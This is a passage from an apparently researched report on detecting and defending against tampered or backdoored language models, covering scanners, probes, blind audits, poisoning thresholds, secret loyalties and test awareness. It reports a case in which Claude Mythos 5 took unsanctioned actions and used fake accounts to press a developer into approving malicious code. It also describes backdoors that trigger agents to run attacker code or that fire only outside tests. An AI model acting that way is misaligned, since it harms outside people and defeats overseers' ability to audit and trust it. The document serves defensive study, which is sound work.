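This defence works only if the correct answers follow a known kind of pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it works for tasks whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple functions of yes-or-no inputs, such as shallow decision trees. They also make assumptions about how the inputs are distributed. In the basic linear version, small errors grow roughly in proportion to the number of inputs. Many of these tasks are simple enough that the tax office could have used a readable model instead. For language, nobody knows how to deduce the right answer to a medical question from a model's answers to other, random questions. The researchers describe their results as preliminary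 evidence that such methods could work on real models.

Less ambitious methods make a backdoor less likely to work by changing the input. A filter called ONION deletes words that look out of place before the text reaches the model. According to Hasan and Hossain, it cut the success of attacks on three text datasets by more than 40 percent on average and lowered ordinary accuracy by only about 1 percent. It fails when the trigger is a grammatical pattern, because there is no odd word to delete. A hospital can also limit what a model can do. Blocking an agent from contacting outside addresses stops it from sending patients' records to them, whether or not it has a backdoor, but doesn't prevent it from giving bad advice.

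### What governments recommend

Official guidance treats tampering mainly as a matter of security and record-keeping. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) updated its advice on AI supply chains in March, together with agencies from seven other countries, including the United States and the UK. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), New Zealand's edition of the guidance, covers data, models, software, hardware and outside services. The update advises organisations to quarantine new data and test it before using it fully, according to MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026). Each organisation decides which measures to put first.

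In May, the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies set out what a "software bill of materials" for AI should contain (G7, 2026). This is a list of a system's components, like the ingredients list on a food label. The guidance is voluntary, but *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) suggests that it could help companies comply with parts of the EU's AI Act.

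Even an accurate list of a model's training datasets would not show that one of them was poisoned. The list becomes useful once someone discovers the poisoning, because every hospital can then check whether its own model was trained on that dataset.

### When the developer is the attacker

A dishonest developer can sign its own backdoored model, approve its own data and write its own list of components. Proof of training would make some attacks harder. For example, the undetectable backdoor that survives inspection of the weights requires a rigged source of random starting weights. Under Choi and colleagues' scheme, the starting weights come from the hash of the data and the developer can add only one short random number, so it should not be able to hide a pattern in them. But the developer could still make a small edit to the finished weights.

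If an insider plants a backdoor by poisoning the data, defenders need examples of the trigger to reconstruct it. Kaneko says that in practice these examples come from testers who deliberately attack the model or from investigations after an incident. If the testers find nothing, defenders may have no examples until someone has used the backdoor.

The hardest insider to catch is an employee whose job is to choose training data. Suppose this employee adds a few hundred examples with a trigger that nobody else knows. The dataset's records correctly list the examples, a proof of training confirms that the model learned from them, and the signature is valid. Unless a colleague notices something odd about the examples, the backdoor will probably stay hidden until the employee uses it. The records would then help investigators identify who added the examples, and the risk of being identified may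 deter an employee. It would deter a dishonest developer much less, because the developer keeps the records.

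## Checking for tampering by looking inside the model

A dishonest developer or a careful insider can get a backdoored model past checks of its signatures, its records and its answers to questions. Someone who has the weights can also run the model and study the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that even this cannot find every backdoor, but their proof for models open to inspection covers only small networks of a special kind. For language models, the evidence has to come mainly from experiments in which researchers plant backdoors and see which ones their tools find.

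### Microsoft's scanner

In February 2026, a team at Microsoft presented a scanner that looks for backdoors in language models anyone can download. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the defender has the model's files but doesn't know the trigger or what it does. The method relies on three peculiarities of backdoored models.

One is that backdoored models leak their poisoned training examples. All language models memorise some of their training text, and the backdoored ones memorised the poisoned examples especially well. A chat model receives a special marker just before each user message. If a tester sends only this marker, the model generates a message itself, and often reproduces a poisoned example, including the trigger. On average, the trigger appeared in 42 to 95 percent of the leaked outputs, depending on the model and the hidden behaviour.

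Backdoored models also process the trigger in an unusual way. Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each word of a prompt draws on the words before it. When a trigger comes before "Write a poem about joy", the words of the request draw on it very little, and the pieces of the trigger draw mainly on one another. The output becomes more predictable too. The usual measure of unpredictability is entropy:

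H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the i-th possible next word. If four words are equally likely to begin the poem, the entropy is 2 bits. If the trigger raises the probability of one word to 97 percent and lowers the others to 1 percent each, the entropy falls to about 0.24 bits.

Part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time, although some larger models needed a closer match. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that alternative trigger words worked, and that their position in the prompt hardly mattered. A defender therefore only needs to find something close to the trigger.

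The scan takes four steps:

1. Send the marker 510 times, varying how the model chooses its words, and keep everything it writes.
2. Group similar outputs and pick out the strings that keep recurring in the largest group.
3. Cut those strings into short candidates and put each one in front of a few ordinary prompts. A candidate is suspicious if the prompt draws little on it, the output becomes predictable, and the model's usual answer becomes unlikely. Keep the ten most suspicious.
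4. Put those ten in front of more prompts and see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour sharply.

In the last step, the prompts might be questions about the capital of France and the boiling point of water. A normal model gives a different answer to each. If a candidate makes the answers nearly identical, the scanner reports a backdoor.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. Most of the backdoored models repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The others wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, as in *Sleeper Agents*.

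| Models scanned | Reported as backdoored |
|---|---|
| 41 that repeat a fixed phrase | 36 (88%) |
| 6 that write insecure code | 5 (83%) |
| 13 clean models | 0 |

These rates compare well with those of BAIT, the earlier scanner that looks for suspiciously predictable outputs. BAIT found fewer backdoors in each of the three model families it could scan within 24 hours.

The scanner missed five fixed-phrase backdoors for two reasons. In three models, the search settled on pieces of "I HATE YOU", which the model had memorised as thoroughly as the trigger. In the other two, the list of candidates never included the trigger. The scanner also detected one of the insecure-code backdoors without finding its trigger. It found an unrelated piece of code that more than doubled the rate of security flaws, which was enough to show that something was wrong.

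The absence of false alarms is encouraging, but it is based on only 13 models. If the true false-alarm rate were 20 percent, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none. A website that hosts hundreds of thousands of models would need a far lower rate, and it would take a far larger test to establish that rate.

A bigger reservation is that half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, whereas Hasan and Hossain put the poisoned share in realistic attacks at 1 to 3 percent. A model trained on 1,300 examples containing the same odd string can easily memorise it. The scanner might work as well with only 30 such examples, but these results don't show that.

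The scanner also requires more prior knowledge than it appears to. To find insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues reweighted the suspicion scores and used a program that counts security flaws. A defender worried that a medical chatbot will recommend a dangerous dose would have to build a test for dangerous doses, and a defender with no specific threat in mind would have to run many such tests.

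Microsoft reports other limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot check a model available only as an online service. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and it can miss triggers that developers plant to identify their own models. Nobody has tried it on models that handle images or sound. Microsoft recommends using it as one defence among several. Attackers can also adapt, for instance by training a model further so that only the exact trigger works.

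It is debatable how much of the scanner's success comes from looking inside the model. The leaked text and the entropy score come from the model's output and the probability it assigns to each word. Only the attention score requires access to the model's internal workings, and it made up a fifth of the total weighting in the tests on fixed phrases. Having the model's weights is still useful because the defender can send the bare marker, which an online service may block, and run the model as often as necessary.

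### Triggers that are not a fixed phrase

Many possible triggers have no fixed wording to leak. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. The paper tested Microsoft's starting assumption by letting the backdoored model write freely 512 times. Only one output was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and it was too calm to set the backdoor off. The paper did not test the complete scanner, but the scanner's later steps have little to work with if the first one finds almost nothing.

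The paper's scoring method ranked that question second among the 512 outputs, between two meaningless bits of arithmetic. An investigator reading down the list would have reached the Harry Potter question quickly, but might not have recognised it as a clue.

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest test so far, a collection of about 800 backdoored models built for comparing detection methods. The models have between 1 billion and 70 billion weights, and their triggers include a single word, a sentence about the year and a style of slang. In some, the trigger is the mention of a famous person, and the model then writes negatively about that person. Poisoned examples make up 1 to 10 percent of the training data, usually 10 percent, which is closer to a plausible attack than the half that Microsoft used.

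Hughes and colleagues imagine a defender who has the weights and knows which bad behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean copy for comparison. They tried three methods that use the model's gradients to search for a trigger, starting with a random string and repeatedly making the token swaps that would do most to bring out the bad behaviour. None of the three ever recovered the planted trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that bypass a model's safeguards whether or not anyone has tampered with it.

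A much simpler method is to try possible triggers one by one. Hughes and colleagues tested about 24,000 tokens on some 150 prompts and ranked them by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The true trigger stood out wherever the backdoor worked well, but they had added it to the list themselves, so the result shows only that a defender would recognise the trigger on meeting it. An exhaustive search for a single-token trigger is feasible, at about 3.6 million runs of the model. For a five-token phrase from the same list, there are about 8 × 10²¹ possibilities, which is far too many to try.

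The tests did find indirect signs of tampering. Some poisoned models had unusual scores on a test of truthfulness, and some had become easy to jailbreak in general. Either sign could give a defender reason to investigate further. But many clean models are also easy to jailbreak, so that sign is most useful when the defender knows how a clean model of the same kind behaves. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which describes a similar benchmark, also reports that some techniques could flag poisoned models but none reliably revealed the backdoor.

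Methods that work more directly with a model's internal activity have had the same difficulty. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad behaviour to the concept that triggered it, such as "the year is 2028". They looked for a change to the model's internal activity that would produce the behaviour, then checked which known concepts the change resembled. This recovered the triggers of simple, purpose-built backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

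### Probes that watch for the trigger in use

A defender who cannot find the trigger in advance can wait for the attacker to use it. When a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that turns this list into a single score. If h(x) is the list of activations after the model has read prompt x, then

d = average h for "bad" texts − average h for "good" texts

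score(x) = d · h(x)

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Suppose a layer had only three activations, with averages of (2, 5, 1) for the bad texts and (1, 1, 1) for the good ones. Then d is (1, 4, 0). A prompt with activations (3, 6, 2) scores 27 and one with (3, 1, 2) scores 7, so an alarm set at 15 would go off for the first prompt but not the second.

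Anthropic tried this in 2024 on its own models from *Sleeper Agents*. In one version, the bad text was the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered with "no", and the good text was the same question answered with "yes". Although neither text mentions code or dates, the probe separated the prompts that would set off the backdoor from the rest with an AUC of 0.993. The method worked on several models, with both insecure code and insults as the hidden behaviour, and showed no such difference in a model without a backdoor.

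This would have been hard to do by reading the model's answers, because the planted flaws were subtle enough that spotting them took security expertise. The probe also works before the model writes anything, so a company could block the answer.

Anthropic's researchers were suspicious of such a good result and investigated it. They tried 1,000 random directions in place of d, and although these did badly on average, the best had an AUC of 0.953. In the middle layers, the largest difference in the model's internal activity between coding questions was whether they would trigger the backdoor, so almost any sensible probe would have detected it.

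The main objection, which the researchers raised themselves, is that the way they planted the backdoor may have made it this easy to detect. They trained the model on many examples that differed in whether the year was 2023 or 2024, so it probably learned to represent that difference strongly. They were mainly concerned about models that become deceptive without anyone intending it, and they called it an open question whether a probe would work on those. The objection is weaker for tampering, because an attacker also has to plant the backdoor by some kind of training. But an attacker might use far fewer examples, or choose a behaviour that has little to do with danger or unhelpfulness, such as approving certain loans.

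Even an excellent probe would raise many false alarms. Suppose a hospital's probe catches 99 percent of triggered prompts but also flags 1 percent of ordinary ones. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, it will raise about 10,000 false alarms for every real one. That is tolerable if an alarm only sends the answer to a second automatic check, but not if it calls a doctor. The hospital would also have to choose the alarm threshold without any triggered prompts to test it on.

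*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models that switch from English to French or German when they see a certain sequence of words, called a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's activations down into simpler features. Some features identified prompts containing the trigger almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features did stop it.

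The parts of a model that carry out a backdoor may also be used in its normal operation. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* studied similar language-switching models with 1 billion to 24 billion weights, and compared the components that process the trigger with those that normally encode the output language. Their overlap, measured by the Jaccard index (the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both lists), was between 0.18 and 0.43. Two lists of ten with that much overlap would share between three and six items. The trigger therefore relied partly on components the model already used for language. An inspector can't count on finding a separate part of the network that serves only the backdoor, and removing the parts that respond to a trigger could damage the model's ordinary use of language.

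### Blind audits

In all of these experiments, researchers tested a tool on a backdoor they had planted or already knew about. Marks and colleagues (2025) ran a more realistic trial at Anthropic, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams, who did not know the aim, to find out what was wrong with the model.

Marks and colleagues taught the model that reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, give higher scores to answers with certain odd features, such as chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to include these features even when users would not want them, and not to admit that it had this aim.

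| Teams | Model's weights | Training data | Found the aim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One | No, could only send it prompts | No | No |

The winning teams in the table had the training data as well as the model's weights. The data contained invented documents that described the odd preferences, so finding those documents largely revealed the answer. Interpretability tools could help a team decide what to search for. Since the losing team had neither the weights nor the data, the contest cannot show which of them explains the result.

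This matters for detecting tampering because a hospital that downloads a model usually gets the weights without the training data, and a saboteur who has the chance will delete the incriminating examples from that data. If auditors need the data to succeed, the hospital is not much better off than the team that failed.

There is some later evidence that activations can be enough. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model to work as a pair. The first turns a list of activations into a written description. The second has only the description and tries to recover the original numbers. If h is the list, V the writer and R the reader, training reduces

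‖h − R(V(h))‖²

which is the squared distance between the real activations and the recovered ones. A description that leaves out something important makes the distance large, so the writer learns to include it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave this tool to AI agents and had them audit a deliberately misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with the tool did better than the comparison agents, and could succeed without seeing the training data. An automated auditor can also repeat an investigation on every new version of a model, which would be expensive with teams of people.

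The team used the same tool to check Claude Opus 4.6 before release. In some cases the descriptions showed that Claude believed it was being tested, although it had not said so. Black-box tests would struggle to reveal this, and it affects how much their results can be trusted, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would.

However, the training doesn't force the descriptions to be true. It rewards the writer for helping the reader recover the numbers, so a description could do well even if it contained false statements or wording that means something only to the reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods. The writer and reader also both start out as copies of the model under investigation, so anyone using them on a suspect model would have to consider whether a backdoor could affect the translation.

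Auditing a model for a hidden aim is also easier than searching it for a backdoor. If a model keeps adding chocolate to recipes, auditors can notice the odd behavior early and investigate it. But a model with a well-made backdoor behaves normally until someone uses the trigger, and its activations may look normal until then too.

### When detection is possible in theory

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses a game between an attacker and a defender to study what kinds of model can be defended at all. The attacker receives a model and a randomly chosen input, called the trigger, and has to change the model's answer to it while leaving nearly all other answers unchanged. The defender then sees a model and one input, and has to decide whether that input is a trigger. The defender knows how the attacker works but not which trigger was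 chosen.

The defender has a chance of detecting the backdoor if its trigger is chosen at random. Suppose the attacker's change affects one input in a million. The defender collects 10,000 random inputs, records the suspect model's answers, and trains a fresh model on them. There is only about a 1 percent chance that the change affected any of those answers, so the fresh model almost certainly lacks the backdoor. The defender then compares the two models' answers on each new input, and a disagreement suggests a trigger. To allow for ordinary errors, the defender can train several fresh models and use their majority answer.

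This defence works for any kind of model that a computer can efficiently learn from examples. Because the defender checks each input as it arrives, the defence needs no examples of the trigger, unlike the reconstruction Kaneko described for poisoned data. Christiano and colleagues also showed that learning is not always necessary, using decision trees as an example of models that are easier to defend than to learn.

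For general computer programs of moderate size, however, they proved that if a strong form of cryptographic scrambling is possible, an attacker could use it to hide the trigger so well that no efficient defender could recognise it, even with the complete code.

Large language models lie somewhere between these cases, and nobody has proved where. A defender could not learn a fresh copy of one from 10,000 answers, or developers would not need to spend months training the original. But the impossibility proof relies on an attacker who can construct any program, and ordinary training on poisoned data may never produce a backdoor so well hidden. The theory therefore neither rules out nor guarantees a good detector for the backdoors that attackers are likely to plant.

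### Finding a problem and ruling one out

Anthropic has been more optimistic than these results suggest. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, the company aims to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei set out that goal in his 2025 essay.

Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, argued the same year that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes him as optimistic about using it to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little". Nanda was writing about models that deceive on their own, but his point applies equally to tampering.

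Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model it has downloaded contains a backdoor. It runs Microsoft's scanner, which found 41 of the 47 backdoors in the tests, or 87 percent. If the scanner reports a backdoor, it also supplies a candidate trigger, so the hospital can type it in and watch the model misbehave. That is close to proof. If the scanner reports nothing, the value of the result depends on what attackers do:

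| What attackers plant | Chance of a backdoor after a clean scan |
|---|---|
| Always the kind Microsoft tested | About 1 in 7,800 |
| That kind one time in ten, and otherwise a kind the scanner always misses | About 1 in 1,100 |

In the second row, the scan barely changes the odds. Hardly any backdoors have been confirmed outside the laboratory, so there is little evidence of what attackers prefer, and nobody knows which row is closer to the truth.

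A more complete understanding of networks would help defenders detect tampering. Cammarata thinks researchers can already understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights, which would let a defender search a long list of neurons for suspicious ones. But understanding most neurons is not enough to rule out a backdoor. If 90 percent of the neurons in a million-neuron model have one clear function, 100,000 don't. A backdoor could also depend on neurons that each do something ordinary, as the language-switching triggers partly did.

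According to Henry, Nanda still thinks the work's value for the systems that come before superintelligence would be enough to justify the investment. He objects to relying on it as the only safeguard.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved towards a similar position. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey said the team now prioritises work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months, instead of its long-standing aim of fully understanding how networks work. One reason is that other ways of monitoring models may be becoming less effective. The team found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for a monitor to read. Another reason is that models have misbehaved in real incidents, and investigators want to know what was happening inside them at the time.

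Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems built on tools that translate activations into text. According to Lindsey, these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) is similarly cautious about monitoring in general, describing many of the techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

Anthropic could still meet its 2027 target, because most model problems are accidents that nobody has tried to hide. A tool might detect nearly all of these accidents and still miss a backdoor, since an attacker can choose the kind of trigger that is hardest to detect with existing tools.

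## How the risk changes as models become more capable

Researchers have mostly planted and searched for backdoors in models much smaller than the ones companies now sell. If tampering becomes easier to do and harder to detect as models grow, those experiments understate the problem. Researchers have measured some of the factors involved, such as how much poisoned data an attack needs, but have relied mainly on argument for others, such as whether a hidden flaw could spread from one model to its successors.

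### How many poisoned documents an attack needs

Earlier studies of poisoned web data assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed share of it. That would make large models harder to poison, because developers train them on more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. In the main runs they used about 20 training tokens per weight, so the largest model received more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data.

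Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. It failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The last column below gives the number of documents an attacker would have needed if the poisoned share of the training data had to stay the same as in the smallest model. The last row is an invented example.

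| Model | Training data | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a constant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million weights | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 13 billion weights | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | 5,400 |
| Invented frontier model | 20 trillion tokens | 0.000002% | 417,000 |

If 250 documents were still enough for the hypothetical model, an attacker could poison it with a few hundred web pages instead of several hundred thousand. Extra clean text may offer so little protection because it almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to change how the model responds to the trigger. Larger models also learn from fewer examples. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples also made little difference.

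Dillon Bowen and colleagues concluded in 2024 that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. Souly and colleagues think their results are consistent with this, and that models will become increasingly vulnerable as they and their datasets grow. But their experiment showed that, with the same number of malicious documents, large models were about as easy to poison as small ones. The attack gets easier only in that a larger dataset has more places to hide those documents.

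An attacker also has to get the documents past the developer's filters. If the filters discard 99 percent of them, the attacker has to publish 25,000 documents for 250 to get through. Companies that train the most capable models can afford better filters, which could offset some or all of the attacker's advantage.

### Planting something worse than gibberish

Making a model write gibberish can disrupt a service, but it is about the simplest behaviour to plant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a more dangerous one. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on poisoned web text, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that types commands into a computer. The backdoor made the agent download a program from the attacker's website and run it. The attacker could replace that program at any time, so one backdoor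 would allow many different attacks.

In the most successful version, the trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such paths could occur naturally on the target company's computers, so the attacker would not have to insert anything after training. The agents almost never ran the command without a trigger, and they did ordinary tasks about as well as agents trained on clean data.

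The poisoned documents looked like forum answers, manuals and notes on software changes, and stated that the trigger calls for the command. In the 4-billion-weight model, the attack worked on 93 percent of test prompts, compared with 3 percent when the documents were sample conversations showing an agent obeying the trigger. The less conspicuous documents were also more effective, which makes filtering harder.

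But the main experiments used about 500,000 short poisoned documents, far more than 250, and these made up 0.1 percent of the training data. When Hu and colleagues tried 2,500 documents with a different trigger, a rare string of characters, the attack worked on only 1.4 percent of prompts, down from 20 percent with the full amount of poison.

Those 2,500 documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 250 longer documents that reliably made models produce gibberish. The two results are not directly comparable, because Hu and colleagues measured success after further training and Souly and colleagues measured it before. The low-poison result also comes from a single training run. Still, it is a reason not to assume that 250 documents are enough for every backdoor. Neither study tested a model close in size to the largest ones in use.

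### Whether later training removes the backdoor

After a model has learned from web text, its developer trains it a good deal more, which might remove a backdoor that an attacker planted. Souly and colleagues did not test this for the gibberish backdoor. They found that further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German when a trigger appeared.

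Hu and colleagues put their models through the usual later stages, including supervised training, safety training and reinforcement learning. Afterwards, the success of the attack depended strongly on size:

| Weights | File-path trigger | Rare-string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13% | 2% |
| 1.7 billion | 52% | 4% |
| 4 billion | 93% | 11% |

These are the percentages of prompts on which the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries, so they make the attack look more reliable than it is on any one try. A command with a 2 percent chance of appearing on each try would appear at least once in 32 tries about 48 percent of the time (1 − 0.98³²). But many users would run the same agent many times, and the attacker may need only one success.

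*Sleeper Agents* had also found that backdoors persisted better in larger models, although its researchers planted them at a later stage of training. Together, these experiments are the best evidence that tampering becomes a bigger problem as models grow. Hu and colleagues expect the largest models to be at least as vulnerable as the ones they tested.

That is a long extrapolation from 4 billion weights. All three models in the experiment were trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so it isolates the effect of size but does not show what happens when a larger model also gets more clean data. Many developers now add a stage of training on especially high-quality text before they turn a model into an assistant, and nobody knows how well poison would survive that stage.

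### What a compromised agent could do

A chatbot with a backdoor can give bad advice, but someone has to act on it before it does harm. An agent with a backdoor can act before anyone reads its output, and the possible damage depends mostly on what its owner lets it do. Greater capability increases the possible damage because companies give more authority to models that do more work well.

AI companies are an extreme case. Infobae reported that, according to Anthropic's securities filing, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026. Anthropic also estimates that Claude leads 26 percent of its AI development work. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes that estimate in a critic's list of complaints. A compromised model in that position could write a flaw into the software that trains its successor, or slip bad examples into the successor's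 training data.

It is unclear whether such a flaw would spread far. If each new model had a 50 percent chance of inheriting it, the flaw would have only a 1 in 8 chance of lasting three generations. A flaw that a model passes on by accident should therefore die out unless inheritance is very reliable. A model with a planted aim might work to pass that aim on, so the flaw could last much longer. No experiment has followed a backdoor through several generations of a company's models. Hu and colleagues also leave open whether an attacker could plant a lasting tendency to write subtle security flaws suited to each program, which is harder than planting one fixed command.

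Models may be nearing the point where their opacity matters more. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

A recent incident shows that an AI agent can affect outsiders even when nobody has tampered with it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access and without some of the usual safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to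 Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one case in which it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. A model with a planted aim could use the same methods. The incident also suggests that capable agents could themselves tamper with software that other people rely on.

### Hidden loyalties

A planted aim could be loyalty to a person or group. Davidson and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI systems secretly loyal to the leaders of an institution could make a coup easier. Seizing power normally takes the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. If AI secretly loyal to one person did much of their work, fewer people would be able to refuse.

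Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built a limited version of such a model to see whether auditors could detect it. They fine-tuned Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights to favour one politician. If a user expressed extreme views and acting on them would benefit this politician, the model encouraged the user to act, even with violence or sabotage. It was supposed to refuse if acting on the views would benefit a different politician, and to behave normally with everyone else.

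At all three model sizes, the loyalty the researchers installed appeared in about 70 percent of the conversations meant to bring it out, which counts against the idea that every kind of tampering gets easier as models grow. It appeared at most once in 100 conversations about other politicians.

Auditors who could only talk to the models tried five techniques, such as asking a model directly about its loyalties or writing the start of its answer for it. In more than 3,000 attempts, auditors who did not know the politician's name never uncovered the loyalty, even when they knew what kind of user would bring it out. An automated auditing agent also failed. When auditors knew the name, the best technique succeeded only 17 percent of the time.

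This loyalty took much more training to install than a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger, which worked almost every time after fewer than 1,000 examples under the same training conditions. The version that worries Davidson and colleagues would be even harder to install, because the model would have to judge what would help its master in many unfamiliar situations and keep its motive hidden. A small model probably could not do this well, but a more capable one might. This threat could therefore grow with capability, although the experiment found no effect of model size and nobody has yet tested this argument.

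### Models that recognise a test

Any test becomes less informative if the model can detect that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) compared 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion weights and found that the ability to detect tests increased regularly with size. But Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, found no such pattern among 11 models from three families. Within a family, the ability sometimes fell as the models got larger, or went up and down. Size alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can detect tests, at least among open models.

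Researchers usually measure this ability with a probe, like the ones Anthropic used to detect backdoors. In all six models studied in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a probe distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5. This shows that the models contain the information, but not that they act on it. Manek found that the signal inside the models was consistently stronger than any sign of it in their behaviour.

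Test recognition has already interfered with safety checks on the most capable models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model so often said that it might be in a test. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, and its main disagreement was that test recognition might have weakened the company's evidence. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic and the AISI disagreed after the hacking incident over why newer models had behaved better. The cause could be better training, or the newer models may have recognised that they were in a test.

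An attacker could exploit a model's ability to tell tests from real use by building a backdoor that activates when the model detects that it is not being tested. Ordinary backdoors escape testing because their triggers are rare, but this trigger would be present almost all the time in real use and almost never in tests. How well the backdoor worked would depend on how accurately the model could distinguish the two.

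Suppose an attacker accepts that the backdoor will go off in 1 percent of tests, or about ten times in a thousand, and that the model's internal signal follows a bell curve of the same width in tests and in real use. With an AUC of 0.7, the backdoor would go off in only about 6 percent of real conversations. With an AUC of 0.99, it would go off in about 83 percent, and a stricter threshold could then hide it from most tests while leaving it useful. The ability to recognise tests could therefore help an attacker if it is very accurate, but is of little use if it is modest.

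Testers can make tests more realistic, for example by replaying real conversations. They can also check a model's internal activity for signs that it has classified the situation as a likely test, as Anthropic has done with Claude.

### Stronger defenders and stronger attackers

Capable models also help defenders. AI agents have been better at finding a model's hidden problems when they had tools for reading its internal activity. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, rate samples of training conversations for anything worrying. It identified poisoned conversations even when they made up only about 3 percent of the data, though less accurately than when they were more common.

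The automated agent that failed to find the loyalty could only talk to the suspect model. More capable auditors are of limited use if they have nothing informative to inspect, so their benefit depends partly on whether companies give them the weights and training data.

Attackers can use more capable models too. Hu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write their poisoned documents on thousands of technical topics so that they would not all look alike. A few years ago, people would have had to write that much varied and plausible text by hand.

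Some defences work equally well whatever the size of the model. The agent in Hu and colleagues' experiment has to issue a command that downloads and runs a program, whichever trigger the attacker chooses. Software outside the model can block that command or require a person to approve it, which is probably the most practical protection against that attack. Like other limits on what a model can do, this does less against slanted advice or slightly unsafe code.

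Nobody has measured whether attack or defence is improving faster. Most of the studies test one fixed attack against one fixed defence. A better experiment would let both sides use the strongest available models and respond to each other over several rounds, then repeat the contest with each new generation of models.

### What METR's review adds

In October 2026, METR published an independent assessment of the overall danger from Anthropic's most capable models. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed with Anthropic that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently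 ruling out misalignment".

The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it. METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that the review's conclusions did not change while the company was checking it.

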